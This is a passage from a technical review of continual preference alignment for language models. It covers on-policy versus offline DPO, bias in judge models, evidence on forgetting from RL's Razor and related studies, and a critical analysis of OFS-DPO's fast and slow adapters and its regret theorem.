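Many papers call this online training, but "online" has two meanings. In continual learning, it means that data, such as preferences, arrive over time and the model trains on them in order. In work on alignment, it usually means that the current model writes answers that are judged straight away. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this second sense. Answers sampled from the current model are called on-policy data.

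A method can learn from a stream of new data without using on-policy data, meaning the model's own current answers, and the reverse is also possible. A company that receives new comparisons of other models' answers every week has a stream but no on-policy data. OFS-DPO, which trains two adapters at different speeds, uses a stream of ready-made pairs like this. Guo and colleagues instead used a fixed list of prompts and sampled fresh answers to them throughout training. A chatbot that learned every day from users' choices between two of its latest answers would have both a stream and on-policy data.

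Pairs sampled from the starting model are strictly on-policy only until the first update, because every update changes the model. How far the answers are from what the model would write probably matters more. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large gave its own summaries clearly higher log-probabilities than summaries by a different model, PaLM 2-S.

### The on-policy DPO loop

Earlier methods had already sampled new answers and labelled them with a reward model. Guo and colleagues replaced the reward model with a language model that compares the answers directly. The loop has five steps:

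1. Draw a batch of prompts from the new domain.
2. Sample two answers to each prompt from the current model.
3. Have a judge choose the better answer. The judge can be a person, a reward model or another language model.
4. Compute the DPO loss on these pairs, using a frozen reference model, and update the model.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated model and sample new answers.

The update in step 4 treats the answers and the judge's choice as fixed data, although the answers depend on the parameters being trained. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common variant that samples several answers per prompt, scores them with a reward model and pairs the best with the worst.

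DPO on fixed pairs can shift probability to answers that appear in no pair, and the pairs can't correct this. When the loop draws fresh samples, an answer that becomes more likely starts to appear in them, and the judge can reject it. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives a narrow example. Offline DPO with a low beta often broke the required output format. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers per prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average, kept the format in every test, even with no KL penalty, because each badly formatted answer immediately received less reward. But the loop corrects only answers to the prompts it samples, so if old prompts are left out, their answers can get worse without being corrected.

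### How much of the gain comes from the judge?

Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small model, with the much larger PaLM 2-L as judge. Human raters then compared the trained model's answers with those of a model trained with ordinary offline DPO.

| Task | On-policy DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
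| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

On the summaries, the offline model's win rate against its starting point fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the on-policy model's win rate kept rising. Guo and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting on the fixed pairs.

However, the comparison changed both the answers and the judge that labeled them. The offline pairs had human labels and the on-policy pairs had labels from PaLM 2-L, so the better results could come from the fresh answers, the judge, or both. A test of smaller judges in the same paper suggests that the judge matters a great deal. When a separate model, Gemini Pro, scored the summaries, on-policy DPO beat offline DPO 82.1 percent of the time with PaLM 2-L as judge, but only 46.7 percent with PaLM 2-S and 35.8 percent with PaLM 2-XS, even though the answers were on-policy in all three runs.

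*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) also ran controlled experiments and identified the explicit preference model that iterative DPO adds as a key factor in its advantage. Zhang's method trains such a model first, then uses that model's knowledge in offline training. A developer who only wants better answers in the new domain may therefore get much of the benefit by applying a good judge to existing answers. Neither paper tested whether the model kept an earlier preference.

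### Costs and errors of the judge

Guo and colleagues saw a visible change in behaviour after about 2,000 steps of 128 prompts each, or about 256,000 pairs of sampled answers. The judge read every pair twice to cancel its bias towards one position. Human judges would be far too expensive at this scale, and the best model judges may be too. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 with up to 32,000 reasoning tokens as an expert judge, but called direct training on its scores impractical. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 did most of the judging, guided by the expert's feedback.

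PaLM 2-L, the judge, agreed with human preferences on 73 percent of the summary pairs and about 70 percent of the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. Random errors would largely average out. A consistent bias is more dangerous when the model trains on its own current answers than when it trains on a fixed dataset, because the model moves towards the kind of answer the judge rates too highly, and the next batch then contains more answers of that kind.

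Guo and colleagues' model wrote much longer answers than its rivals, but raters still preferred its answers when they compared answers of similar length. Instructing the judge to favour very short answers cut the model's average answer length from about 120 tokens to 40 and lowered its human quality score from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5.

When a model is trained on a sequence of domains, the judge may also apply only the newest criterion. If a developer asks it which answer is more helpful, it may choose the less safe one, and training will then teach the model to produce more such answers. The developer can address this by adding the old criterion to the judge's instructions. In their harmlessness experiment, Guo and colleagues told the judge to consider both qualities and to give harmlessness priority. This requires no stored pairs, but it protects the old preference only on the new domain's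 prompts, and they didn't test it on a sequence of domains.

### RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that on-policy data reduces forgetting. It compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on four new tasks. Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct learned to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions and use software tools, in separate runs, and the robot model OpenVLA 7B learned to pick up a can in a simulator. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For supervised training in mathematics and chemistry, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o wrote the example answers.

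Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning at equal performance on the new task. They measured forgetting in the language models on six general benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. With reinforcement learning, the benchmark scores hardly changed as the new task improved. With supervised fine-tuning they fell, most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss on the benchmarks. In supervised runs on the chemistry questions, the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen 2.5 showed the same trade-off as the 3B version.

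They then looked for a quantity that would predict the loss whatever the training method. The best one was the KL divergence from the old model $\pi_0$ to the new model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathrm{new}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

A developer can estimate the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ between the old model $\pi_0$ and the new model $\pi$ without old data, by sampling answers from the old model and averaging $\log\pi_0(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$. In the language model experiments, a quadratic function of this divergence explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

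The stronger fit, $R^2=0.96$, comes from a network small enough for Shenfeld and colleagues to train to convergence hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify clothing and to recognise whether handwritten digits were even or odd. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so many different output distributions solved the task perfectly. They then trained it only on digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well ($R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58), as did changes in internal activations (0.52 to 0.55).

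Shenfeld and colleagues also used this network for a controlled test of whether the divergence determines forgetting. If it does, supervised training should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning when its labels require little change from the old model's output. For each image, they calculated the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the old model's output, and sampled training labels from it. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the advantage of reinforcement learning came from the answers it led the network to give, and other methods can produce such answers too.

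### An example with three answers

Suppose the old model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only B and C are acceptable in the new task. Many new distributions would solve it. Two of them are:

| | A | B | C | KL(new‖old), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Rescale B and C | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.20 |
| Put everything on C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

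A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The two values are

$$\tfrac23\ln\frac{0.667}{0.2}+\tfrac13\ln\frac{0.333}{0.1}=\ln\frac{1}{0.3}=1.20, \qquad \ln\frac{1}{0.1}=2.30$$

Both distributions always give an acceptable answer, but the second moves almost twice as far. No acceptable distribution has a smaller divergence than the rescaled one.

Sampling from the model favours the solution closer to the old model. The old model writes B twice as often as C, so if training keeps only acceptable samples, two thirds of them are B. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers come from someone else, who may always write C, so the model is trained towards C alone. A fixed set of preference pairs can cause the same problem if C is preferred to A in every pair, because no pair rewards B. If B and C had equal rewards, DPO's ideal solution would still keep them at 2 to 1, but these pairs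 don't show that the rewards are equal.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, converge to the nearest perfect solution. The proof assumes that each update fits the accepted samples almost exactly and that the set of possible policies has a convenient mathematical form, which it generally lacks for neural networks. Even in this example, ordinary small steps behave somewhat differently. If the model is just three adjustable scores, the more likely of the acceptable answers gains probability faster. When A has dropped to 1 percent, B has about 92 percent and C about 7. The divergence from the starting model is then 1.35 nats, which is more than necessary but much less than if all the probability were on C.

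The table and the proof use the divergence from new to old, whereas the fitted predictor uses the divergence from old to new. The predictor would be infinite for both new distributions, because they give A zero probability, but real models never reach exactly zero. If each zero in the table were raised to 0.01 and the other probabilities lowered to compensate, the predictor would be 2.62 for rescaling and 3.34 for concentrating on C, so the ranking would stay the same. In the digit experiment, the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well, with $R^2$ values of 0.96 and 0.93.

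### Would it protect an earlier preference?

*RL's Razor* measured the loss of general abilities after training on a single new task, and its main comparison was with supervised fine-tuning. It didn't test DPO on successive domains. The closest experiment used the chemistry questions to compare two on-policy and two offline training methods. One of the offline methods, SimPO, is a variant of DPO without a reference model. It caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, even though it also learned from bad answers. A simple on-policy method that learned only from correct answers did about as well as GRPO. This is some evidence that fixed pairs are worse for retention than fresh answers. But SimPO's training answers came from other models, and it lacks the reference model that DPO uses to limit how far the model changes.

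Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) addressed the question more directly in *Retaining by Doing* by including safety and conversation in their tests. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They then measured the average loss in performance on the other tasks, a further mathematics test and two sets of safety prompts. The table compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain.

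| Model and new task | Supervised: gain on new task | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on new task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
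| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Because safety is only part of the average, these losses don't show how much safety each model kept. The results on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's chat answers with GPT-4's, are more relevant to preferences. Llama 3.1 8B began with a win rate of 41.6 percent. Supervised training on the three tasks, in separate runs, lowered it to 23.5, 11.6 and 0.0 percent, while reinforcement learning left it at 43.1, 41.2 and 42.0 percent. Reinforcement learning therefore preserved almost all of the general quality of the model's chat answers, which earlier preference training had presumably helped to form.

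Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when the Llama models trained on IFEval, so the penalty can't account for most of the retention. Chen and colleagues also found that supervised training on correct answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but forgetting was mild or absent when the Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of every pass through the data. For DPO, sampling and judging new pairs once per pass seems a sensible compromise because a developer could generate the answers in bulk, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

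Lambert describes this work as sequential training on several tasks, but each run had only one target task. The rewards were also checkable, whereas a preference judge can be wrong, and none of the target tasks required the model to give up behavior that an earlier stage had rewarded.

### Contrary results

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting than *RL's Razor* did. Across the models, methods and tasks they examined, the correlation was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27 percent of the variation. A higher divergence did not always come with more forgetting. Llama 3.2 1B reached a divergence of 70.6 when it learned Countdown with GRPO and lost nothing on other tasks, but it lost 26.2 points after supervised training on IFEval, where the divergence was only 61.1. These divergences were estimated from 100 examples, and those for Countdown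 were much larger under every method, so the numbers may not be comparable between tasks. The divergence is probably most useful for comparing runs on the same new domain, and it can't replace a test on held-out pairs from the old one.

On-policy training also has limits in their simulations. When a model had one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task, reinforcement learning could move the second peak and leave the first in place, whereas imitation took probability from the old peak to cover the target. But reinforcement learning also began to forget as the new target moved further away. When the model started with only one peak, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than imitation (0.70 against 0.64, measured by lost overlap with the old peak).

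Supervised fine-tuning may also be too weak a baseline for judging on-policy methods. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) adapted seven models of up to 80 billion parameters to legal and medical data. DPO caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning and sometimes restored abilities that supervised fine-tuning had damaged. An on-policy method that forgets less than supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't necessarily forget less than DPO. Their results also show why general benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing behaviour. After legal training, one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4 percent in factual accuracy but lost 16.4 percent in multilingual robustness.

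In contrast to *RL's Razor*, *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) suggests that training on fixed pairs can move a model that already covers many behaviours towards the desired one, without the pressure to explore that might make it forget the others. This is an interpretation of the paper's comparison of on-policy and off-policy DPO, and would need a separate test to confirm it.

Experiments with several successive training stages show that on-policy training helps but may not be enough on its own. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot models on successive tasks with reinforcement learning and found little forgetting. This result depended on combining on-policy learning, a large pretrained model and LoRA adapters. Removing any one of them caused catastrophic forgetting.

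*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is closer to preference training, since one of its successive reinforcement learning stages uses human preferences. It argues that training in such a sequence resists forgetting, partly because the rewards in different domains overlap, but warns that forgetting may return when a new reward sharply conflicts with an old one on similar prompts. For example, one stage might reward brief answers and another detailed reasoning. As a precaution, the developers removed mathematics and programming prompts from the preference stage and trained on general domains before specialised ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a conflict between strict instruction following and human preferences, and orders its stages to limit such conflicts. It also adds on-policy distillation, in which the model learns from teacher models on its own answers, to recover what earlier stages had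 lost.

A preference sequence may contain conflicting rewards. In Bhandari and colleagues' HH-RLHF runs, for example, harmlessness training worked against helpfulness. If a judge rewards refusals, the model will learn to refuse even when it trains on its own current answers. On-policy data should help more with accidental changes, which come from imitating unfamiliar text rather than from the new criterion.

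A direct test would repeat their sequence with two versions of the second stage, one using answers from another model and one using fresh answers from the model being trained. Both versions would need the same prompts, number of updates and judge, or it would again be impossible to separate the effect of the answers' source from that of label quality. Comparing the two versions' held-out margins on the old domain, once both reached the same score on the new one, would show how much fresh answers protect the earlier alignment.

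## Fast-slow training with two adapters

OFS-DPO (online fast-slow chasing DPO), which Qi and colleagues proposed in June 2024, trains two LoRA adapters at the same time, one faster than the other. Unlike on-policy training, which uses answers the model generates itself, it trains on ready-made preference pairs as they arrive. OFS-DPO works within one domain, and an extension called COFS-DPO combines the adapters from different domains.

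The idea comes from intraspecific competition, which is competition between members of the same species. Animals that need the same food push each other to adapt, and Qi and colleagues expected two adapters with the same goal to do likewise. They compare this with generative adversarial networks, in which two networks also compete but have opposite goals.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Attach a fast adapter F and a slow adapter S to the same frozen model. The model without either adapter is the reference.
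2. Take the next batch of preference pairs and compute the log-probabilities of both answers with F, with S and with the reference.
3. Update both adapters, each with its own loss. The fast one has twice the learning rate of the slow one (0.000001 against 0.0000005 in the experiments).
4. Every $k$ steps, compare the ordinary DPO losses of the two adapters. If the slow one has the lower loss, swap their roles. In the experiments $k$ was 5 or 10.
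5. At the end of the stream, keep the fast adapter.

A single preference pair now has two reward margins, $m_F$ and $m_S$, one for each adapter and both measured against the reference. Subtracting one from the other cancels the reference and leaves beta times the difference between the two adapters' log-probability gaps. The losses are

$$L_F = -\log\sigma(m_F) - c\,\log\sigma(m_F-m_S), \qquad L_S = -\log\sigma(m_S) + c\,\log\sigma(m_F-m_S)$$

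The first part of each loss is the DPO loss. The second is the chasing term, which has opposite signs in the two losses. The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. For the fast adapter, the chasing term is another DPO loss with the slow adapter as the reference model.

The second adapter adds little memory but a good deal of computation. OFS-DPO takes two training passes and one reference pass per batch, while plain DPO takes one of each.

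### What the gradients do

The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(-z)$. Each adapter's update treats the other adapter as fixed, so the derivatives that matter are

$$\frac{\partial L_F}{\partial m_F} = -\,\sigma(-m_F) - c\,\sigma(m_S-m_F), \qquad \frac{\partial L_S}{\partial m_S} = -\,\sigma(-m_S) - c\,\sigma(m_S-m_F)$$

Every term is negative. Gradient descent therefore raises both margins, and the chasing term pushes each adapter to exceed the other. The minus sign that the slow adapter's margin has inside $\log\sigma(m_F-m_S)$ cancels the opposite sign in front of its chasing term. In terms of the fast adapter's parameters, the full gradient for one pair is

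$$-\beta\,\big[\sigma(-m_F)+c\,\sigma(m_S-m_F)\big]\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_F(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_F(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

In their appendix, Qi and colleagues write the chasing part with a plus sign and the factor $2c$ instead of $c\beta$. Under that formula, gradient descent on the chasing term would lower the fast adapter's margin. The error probably didn't affect the experiments, since training software normally computes the gradient from the loss.

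The chasing weight, $c\,\sigma(m_S-m_F)$, is the same for both adapters. The table gives its size for $c=0.7$ when the fast adapter's margin is 4.

| Slow adapter's margin | Chasing weight for both | DPO weight, fast adapter | DPO weight, slow adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (ahead by 2) | 0.617 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 4 (tie) | 0.350 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2 (behind by 2) | 0.083 | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| 0 (behind by 4) | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.500 |

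The chasing term pushes the fast adapter harder when it falls behind, as the name suggests, but pushes the slow adapter harder when it is ahead. When the slow adapter is far behind, the chasing term hardly affects it, and it is trained mainly by the ordinary DPO loss. As the slow adapter's lead grows, the weight of the push approaches $c$, and its loss has no lower limit because $c\log\sigma(m_F-m_S)$ falls towards minus infinity.

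Two features of the algorithm limit this. The fast adapter has the same chasing weight and twice the learning rate, so it tends to catch up. If the slow adapter has the lower DPO loss at the next comparison, it becomes the fast one. But the comparison uses an average loss, so the slow adapter can still be ahead on some individual pairs.

### Training after the DPO loss has faded

At a margin of 4, plain DPO gives a pair a weight of 0.018, down from 0.5 at the start, so it has nearly stopped learning from that pair. If the two adapters are tied, the chasing term adds 0.35, about twenty times DPO's weight. Qi and colleagues consider this the main benefit of OFS-DPO, because training continues where DPO's gradient would vanish.

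But the tie matters a great deal, and the difference in speed tends to break it. Suppose there is only one pair, each adapter's margin grows in proportion to its learning rate times its total weight, and the roles never swap. With $c=0.7$, the fast adapter reaches a margin of about 7 in the time that plain DPO, at the same learning rate, takes to reach 4. By then the fast adapter leads by about 2.7 and the chasing weight has dropped from 0.35 to about 0.04. If both adapters had the same learning rate, they would stay tied, the chasing weight would stay at 0.35 and the margins would keep growing at the same rate, so the unequal speeds also help slow the margins' growth.

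It is less clear that a developer should want the extra training. DPO weights each pair by its own margin, so a model can still learn new pairs as the gradient on old ones vanishes. If the model ranks a new pair wrongly, plain DPO gives that pair a weight above 0.5, however well the model has learned the earlier pairs.

Qi and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so if all the pairs' weights shrink together, the steps shrink much less. The chasing term may have more effect on how much each pair counts relative to the others. With plain DPO, a pair at a margin of 0 counts about 28 times as much as a pair at a margin of 4. With $c=0.7$ and tied adapters, the weights are 0.85 and 0.368, so the first pair counts only 2.3 times as much as the second. OFS-DPO therefore gives relatively more weight than plain DPO to pairs that the model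 already orders correctly.

This could help if the model has learned a preference only weakly, but it also worsens a known weakness of DPO. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), models trained with DPO overfit the given pairs, which makes them sensitive to noisy data and poor on prompts unlike those in training. If a pair has the wrong label, plain DPO's updates shrink once the model has learned the mistake, but the chasing term keeps widening the margin.

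Qi and colleagues keep the DPO loss in both objectives so that the model does not move too far from the reference. However, that loss keeps falling as a pair's margin grows, without limit, and the chasing term pushes the margin up further. At a beta of 0.1, a margin of 4 means that the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers is 40 larger than in the reference. Qi and colleagues did not measure how far their models had moved from the reference or state which beta they used. A developer who tries the method should track the KL divergence from the reference and the log-probability of the chosen answers, which can fall while the margin grows.

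### What the regret theorem proves

Qi and colleagues also defend OFS-DPO with a theorem about regret, the usual yardstick for algorithms that learn from a stream. Their version compares the model's average loss after $T$ steps with that of the best fixed parameters, $\theta^*$, on the same data:

$$R(T) = \frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[l(\theta_T,x_i)-l(\theta^*,x_i)\big]$$

Here $l$ is the DPO loss and $x_i$ is the pair at step $i$. Low regret is good, and to guarantee it one needs an upper bound, a value that the regret can't exceed. The theorem gives a lower bound:

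$$R(T)\;\ge\; l(\theta_1,x_1)-\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T} l(\theta^*,x_i)-\Big[2-\frac1T+\Big(1-\frac1T\Big)\mathbf 1_{\mathrm{FS}}\Big]Gd-2\Big(1-\frac1T\Big)\ln 2\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_0)}{2}}$$

$G$ bounds the size of the gradient, $d$ bounds how far the parameters move, and $\delta_0$ is a small probability of error. The indicator $\mathbf 1_{\mathrm{FS}}$ is 1 for OFS-DPO and 0 for plain DPO, so the two adapters lower the right-hand side by $(1-1/T)Gd$. Qi and colleagues conclude that OFS-DPO has the advantage over plain DPO.

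That conclusion doesn't follow, because a smaller lower bound only means that the theorem rules out fewer values. Suppose the theorem showed that plain DPO's regret was at least 0.2 and OFS-DPO's was at least 0.1. The actual regret could still be 0.25 for plain DPO and 0.6 for OFS-DPO.

The extra $Gd$ arises because OFS-DPO uses whichever adapter has the lower loss, and the proof, which doesn't determine how much lower that loss is, allows for the largest possible difference. The bound doesn't include the strength of the chasing term or the two learning rates. Replacing the slow adapter with an untrained copy of the model would give the same apparent improvement in the bound.

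The bound is also too loose to rule anything out at ordinary settings. The first term, $l(\theta_1,x_1)$, is $\ln 2$ (0.693), and the terms after it can only lower the total. For the theorem to hold with 95 percent probability over 1,000 steps, $\delta_0$ must be about 0.000026, which makes the last term about 3.2. The right-hand side is then below −2.4 for both methods, but regret can't be negative, because $\theta^*$ is by definition the best choice on these data.

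One of the assumptions also fails in practice. The last term in the bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far averages of bounded quantities stray from their expected value. The proof assumes the DPO loss lies between 0 and $\ln 2$, but the loss exceeds $\ln 2$ whenever a margin is negative. At a margin of −1, it is 1.31. Negative margins are common, and in one of Bhandari and colleagues' runs even an average margin was negative.

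A separate lemma in the paper does give an upper bound, and the idea of competing adapters comes from it. The lemma is adapted from a result about Hedge, an algorithm that keeps a weighted vote over a finite list of candidate models. OFS-DPO does not use such a vote, and Qi and colleagues describe the list of candidates as infinite, in which case the bound is also infinite. They introduce the second adapter by splitting one term of the bound into two, which does not reduce the total. The theory therefore gives a reason to try two adapters, but whether they help has to be judged from the experiments.

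### Results in a single domain

Qi and colleagues tested OFS-DPO on three tasks. GPT-2 Large learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone, GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts, and Pythia-2.8B to answer single questions from HH-RLHF. Each run made one pass over the data on a single GPU. GPT-4 compared the model's output with the dataset's preferred answer, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the model won. The table shows averages over five trials. The starting model had only supervised fine-tuning.

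| Task | Adapter rank | Starting model | PPO | DPO | OFS-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16 | 0.307 | 0.358 | 0.488 | 0.568 |
| Film reviews | 256 | 0.313 | 0.364 | 0.494 | 0.571 |
| Summaries | 16 | 0.128 | 0.136 | 0.194 | 0.223 |
| Summaries | 256 | 0.138 | 0.148 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Dialogue | 16 | 0.132 | 0.147 | 0.192 | 0.231 |
| Dialogue | 256 | 0.138 | 0.155 | 0.203 | 0.253 |

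OFS-DPO came first in all six rows, but each evaluation used only 120 samples. At rank 16, its lead over DPO was therefore about 10 wins per evaluation for film reviews, between 3 and 4 for summaries and 5 for dialogue.

If the five trials used different samples, each average rests on 600 judgements. The standard error of the difference between two methods is then about 0.029 for film reviews and 0.023 for the other two tasks. The lead at rank 16 is 2.8 standard errors for film reviews, 1.3 for summaries and 1.7 for dialogue. Only the lead for film reviews is convincing without the other rows, though the consistent direction adds some support. The trials may instead have shared prompts. In dialogue, the reported spreads at rank 16 are 0.012 for DPO and 0.014 for OFS-DPO, well below the standard deviation of about 0.037 expected from separate random samples of 120. With shared prompts, the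 five trials are weaker evidence of how the models would do on other prompts, but comparing the two methods prompt by prompt could be more precise than these figures suggest.

The order of the answers is another weakness in the evaluation. The printed instructions to GPT-4 list the dataset's answer first and the model's second. If the order never changed, any bias toward one position would shift the win rates of all four methods, so the differences between methods are more trustworthy than the win rates themselves.

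Part of OFS-DPO's gain over DPO could come from a higher learning rate. The adapter that OFS-DPO keeps trains at twice the slow adapter's rate, and DPO may have used the slow rate, as it did in the cross-domain experiments. In an ablation (a test that removes or varies one component), Qi and colleagues varied $c$ from 0 to 0.9 on the film reviews. At $c=0$ the chasing term disappears, leaving two DPO runs at different speeds and a rule for picking the better one. The win rate was then about 50 percent, close to plain DPO's 48.8, so the chasing term seems to account for most of the gain, at least on this task.

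The best setting there also made the chasing weak. The main experiment on film reviews used $c=0.1$, which gives a chasing weight of only 0.05 at a tie, while the experiments on summaries and dialogue used $c=0.7$ and showed smaller gains. If Qi and colleagues chose 0.1 because it scored well in the ablation, the reported win rate is probably somewhat too high. Among ten equally good settings, each measured with a standard error of 0.02, the highest-scoring one will on average look 3 percentage points better than it is.

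Three further ablations, also on film reviews, are less informative. OFS-DPO stayed at least 10 points above PPO as the ratio between the two learning rates varied, but plain DPO was already 13 points above PPO, so the worst ratio may have done no better than DPO. Larger batches and longer intervals between comparisons of the two adapters made the win rate more stable, which is unsurprising when a batch holds only two to four pairs and the comparison decides which adapter to keep. The gradient norms were steadier than with DPO. This agrees with the derivation above, but gradient norms don't measure the quality of the answers.

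None of these experiments measured forgetting, since each tested a model only on the domain it was trained on. A method that learns a new preference more thoroughly could even erode an old one more, because the chasing term, like the DPO loss, applies only to the new pairs.

### Later fast-slow methods

No independent group appears to have published a replication of OFS-DPO. Qi and colleagues still listed the paper as a preprint on their group's website in August 2026, more than two years after its release. Other researchers have since built fast and slow learners for language models, but mostly for tasks with checkable answers. None of the methods below trains a language model on a sequence of preference domains.

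Fast-Slow Training, from *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), is the method furthest from OFS-DPO in design and the most informative about drift. It treats the model's parameters as the slow part and its prompt as the fast part, and it works in cycles. First, a fixed second language model reads the trained model's attempts, criticises them and proposes better instructions, and the method keeps the four or eight best prompts. Then the trained model goes through six steps of reinforcement learning while it answers under all of those prompts. Anything the prompts can convey no longer has to be learned in the weights.

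Most of the experiments used the open model Qwen3-8B. At equal reward, the model diverged up to 70 percent less from the base model with Fast-Slow Training than with reinforcement learning alone. Fast-Slow Training also left the model better able to learn the next task. In one sequence, the model trained for 200 steps each on fact-checking, predicting the output of code, and physics questions. During the second task, accuracy rose by 2.6 points with reinforcement learning alone and by 21.3 points with Fast-Slow Training.

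These results concern learning new tasks more than keeping old ones. Tiwari and colleagues infer less forgetting largely from the smaller divergence, but divergence only roughly predicted forgetting in experiments by Chen, Razin and colleagues. When Tiwari and colleagues tested the two methods on other tasks without the evolved prompts, both did about equally well on average. Fast-Slow Training needed fewer training steps but did not retain visibly more.

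A developer also has to keep the prompts. On the harder fact-checking set, the model with trained weights answered 21.2 percent of questions correctly with the evolved prompt, but only 11.6 percent with the original prompt. For preferences, this dependence on the prompt could be an advantage, because a developer can read and edit a written rule about harmlessness and restore it after any later stage. But the rule offers no protection when a request is sent without it. Tiwari and colleagues suggest preference optimisation as one way to train the slow part but do not test it. In their closest experiment, which used a rubric instead of a checkable answer to score responses, the method also reached a higher score at a lower divergence.

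*Slow-Fast Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the two speeds within a single training step. It makes several quick updates on one batch, moves the parameters part of the way back to where they started, and then makes a slower correction. This partial return limits drift from the model that generated the batch's answers, which helps stabilise reinforcement learning for reasoning. The method doesn't take earlier domains into account.

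One recent method does learn from preference pairs, though it trains a reward model. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) gives each user a separate set of fast weights, so one user's preferences don't overwrite another's. Each of the user's pairs updates the fast weights so that their output for the chosen answer moves, relative to their output for the rejected answer, towards the direction that the reward model associates with high scores. The slower shared parameters learn to use these weights to predict the user's other choices. This changes how the reward model scores answers, and a language model would still have to be trained on the scores.

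The closest relatives of OFS-DPO have two adapters but rely on the slow one to retain what the model has learned. *Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning* (2025), a survey, describes an interpolation-based form of LoRA in which a fast learner adapts to each new task and a slow learner consolidates long-term knowledge. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version in *SuRe*. Only the fast adapter trains on data. After every step, the slow adapter moves a little towards it:

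$$\theta_S \leftarrow \mu\,\theta_S + (1-\mu)\,\theta_F$$

With $\mu=0.995$, a value the paper discusses, the slow adapter is roughly an average of the fast one over the last 200 steps. Changes that persist for many steps therefore reach the slow adapter almost in full, while brief swings mostly cancel out. The finished model uses the slow adapter, whereas OFS-DPO keeps the fast one.

They tested it by training T5, an older language model, on 15 text-classification datasets in sequence. With replay of examples stored at random, final accuracy averaged 69.1 percent for a single adapter and 72.5 percent with the slow adapter. When the memory instead held the examples to which the model had given the lowest probability, the figures were 72.1 and 75.1 percent. On a sequence of four datasets, the slow adapter added only 0.9 points with either selection method. All of these runs used replay, so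 they don't show how much a slow adapter would preserve by itself.

Averaging also slows down new learning. In a stage of 281 steps, as in Bhandari and colleagues' HH-RLHF runs, about a quarter of the slow adapter's final weight would still come from its values before the stage. Some of its apparent retention would then come from not having fully learned the second preference, so a fair comparison would have to match the two adapters on the new domain first. Hazard and colleagues did not use preference data, but a developer who runs sequential DPO can try their idea with little extra compute, because the average needs no gradients and no extra pass over the data. The developer can then score both adapters on the held-out pairs of both domains before choosing one.

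## Combining adapters from different domains

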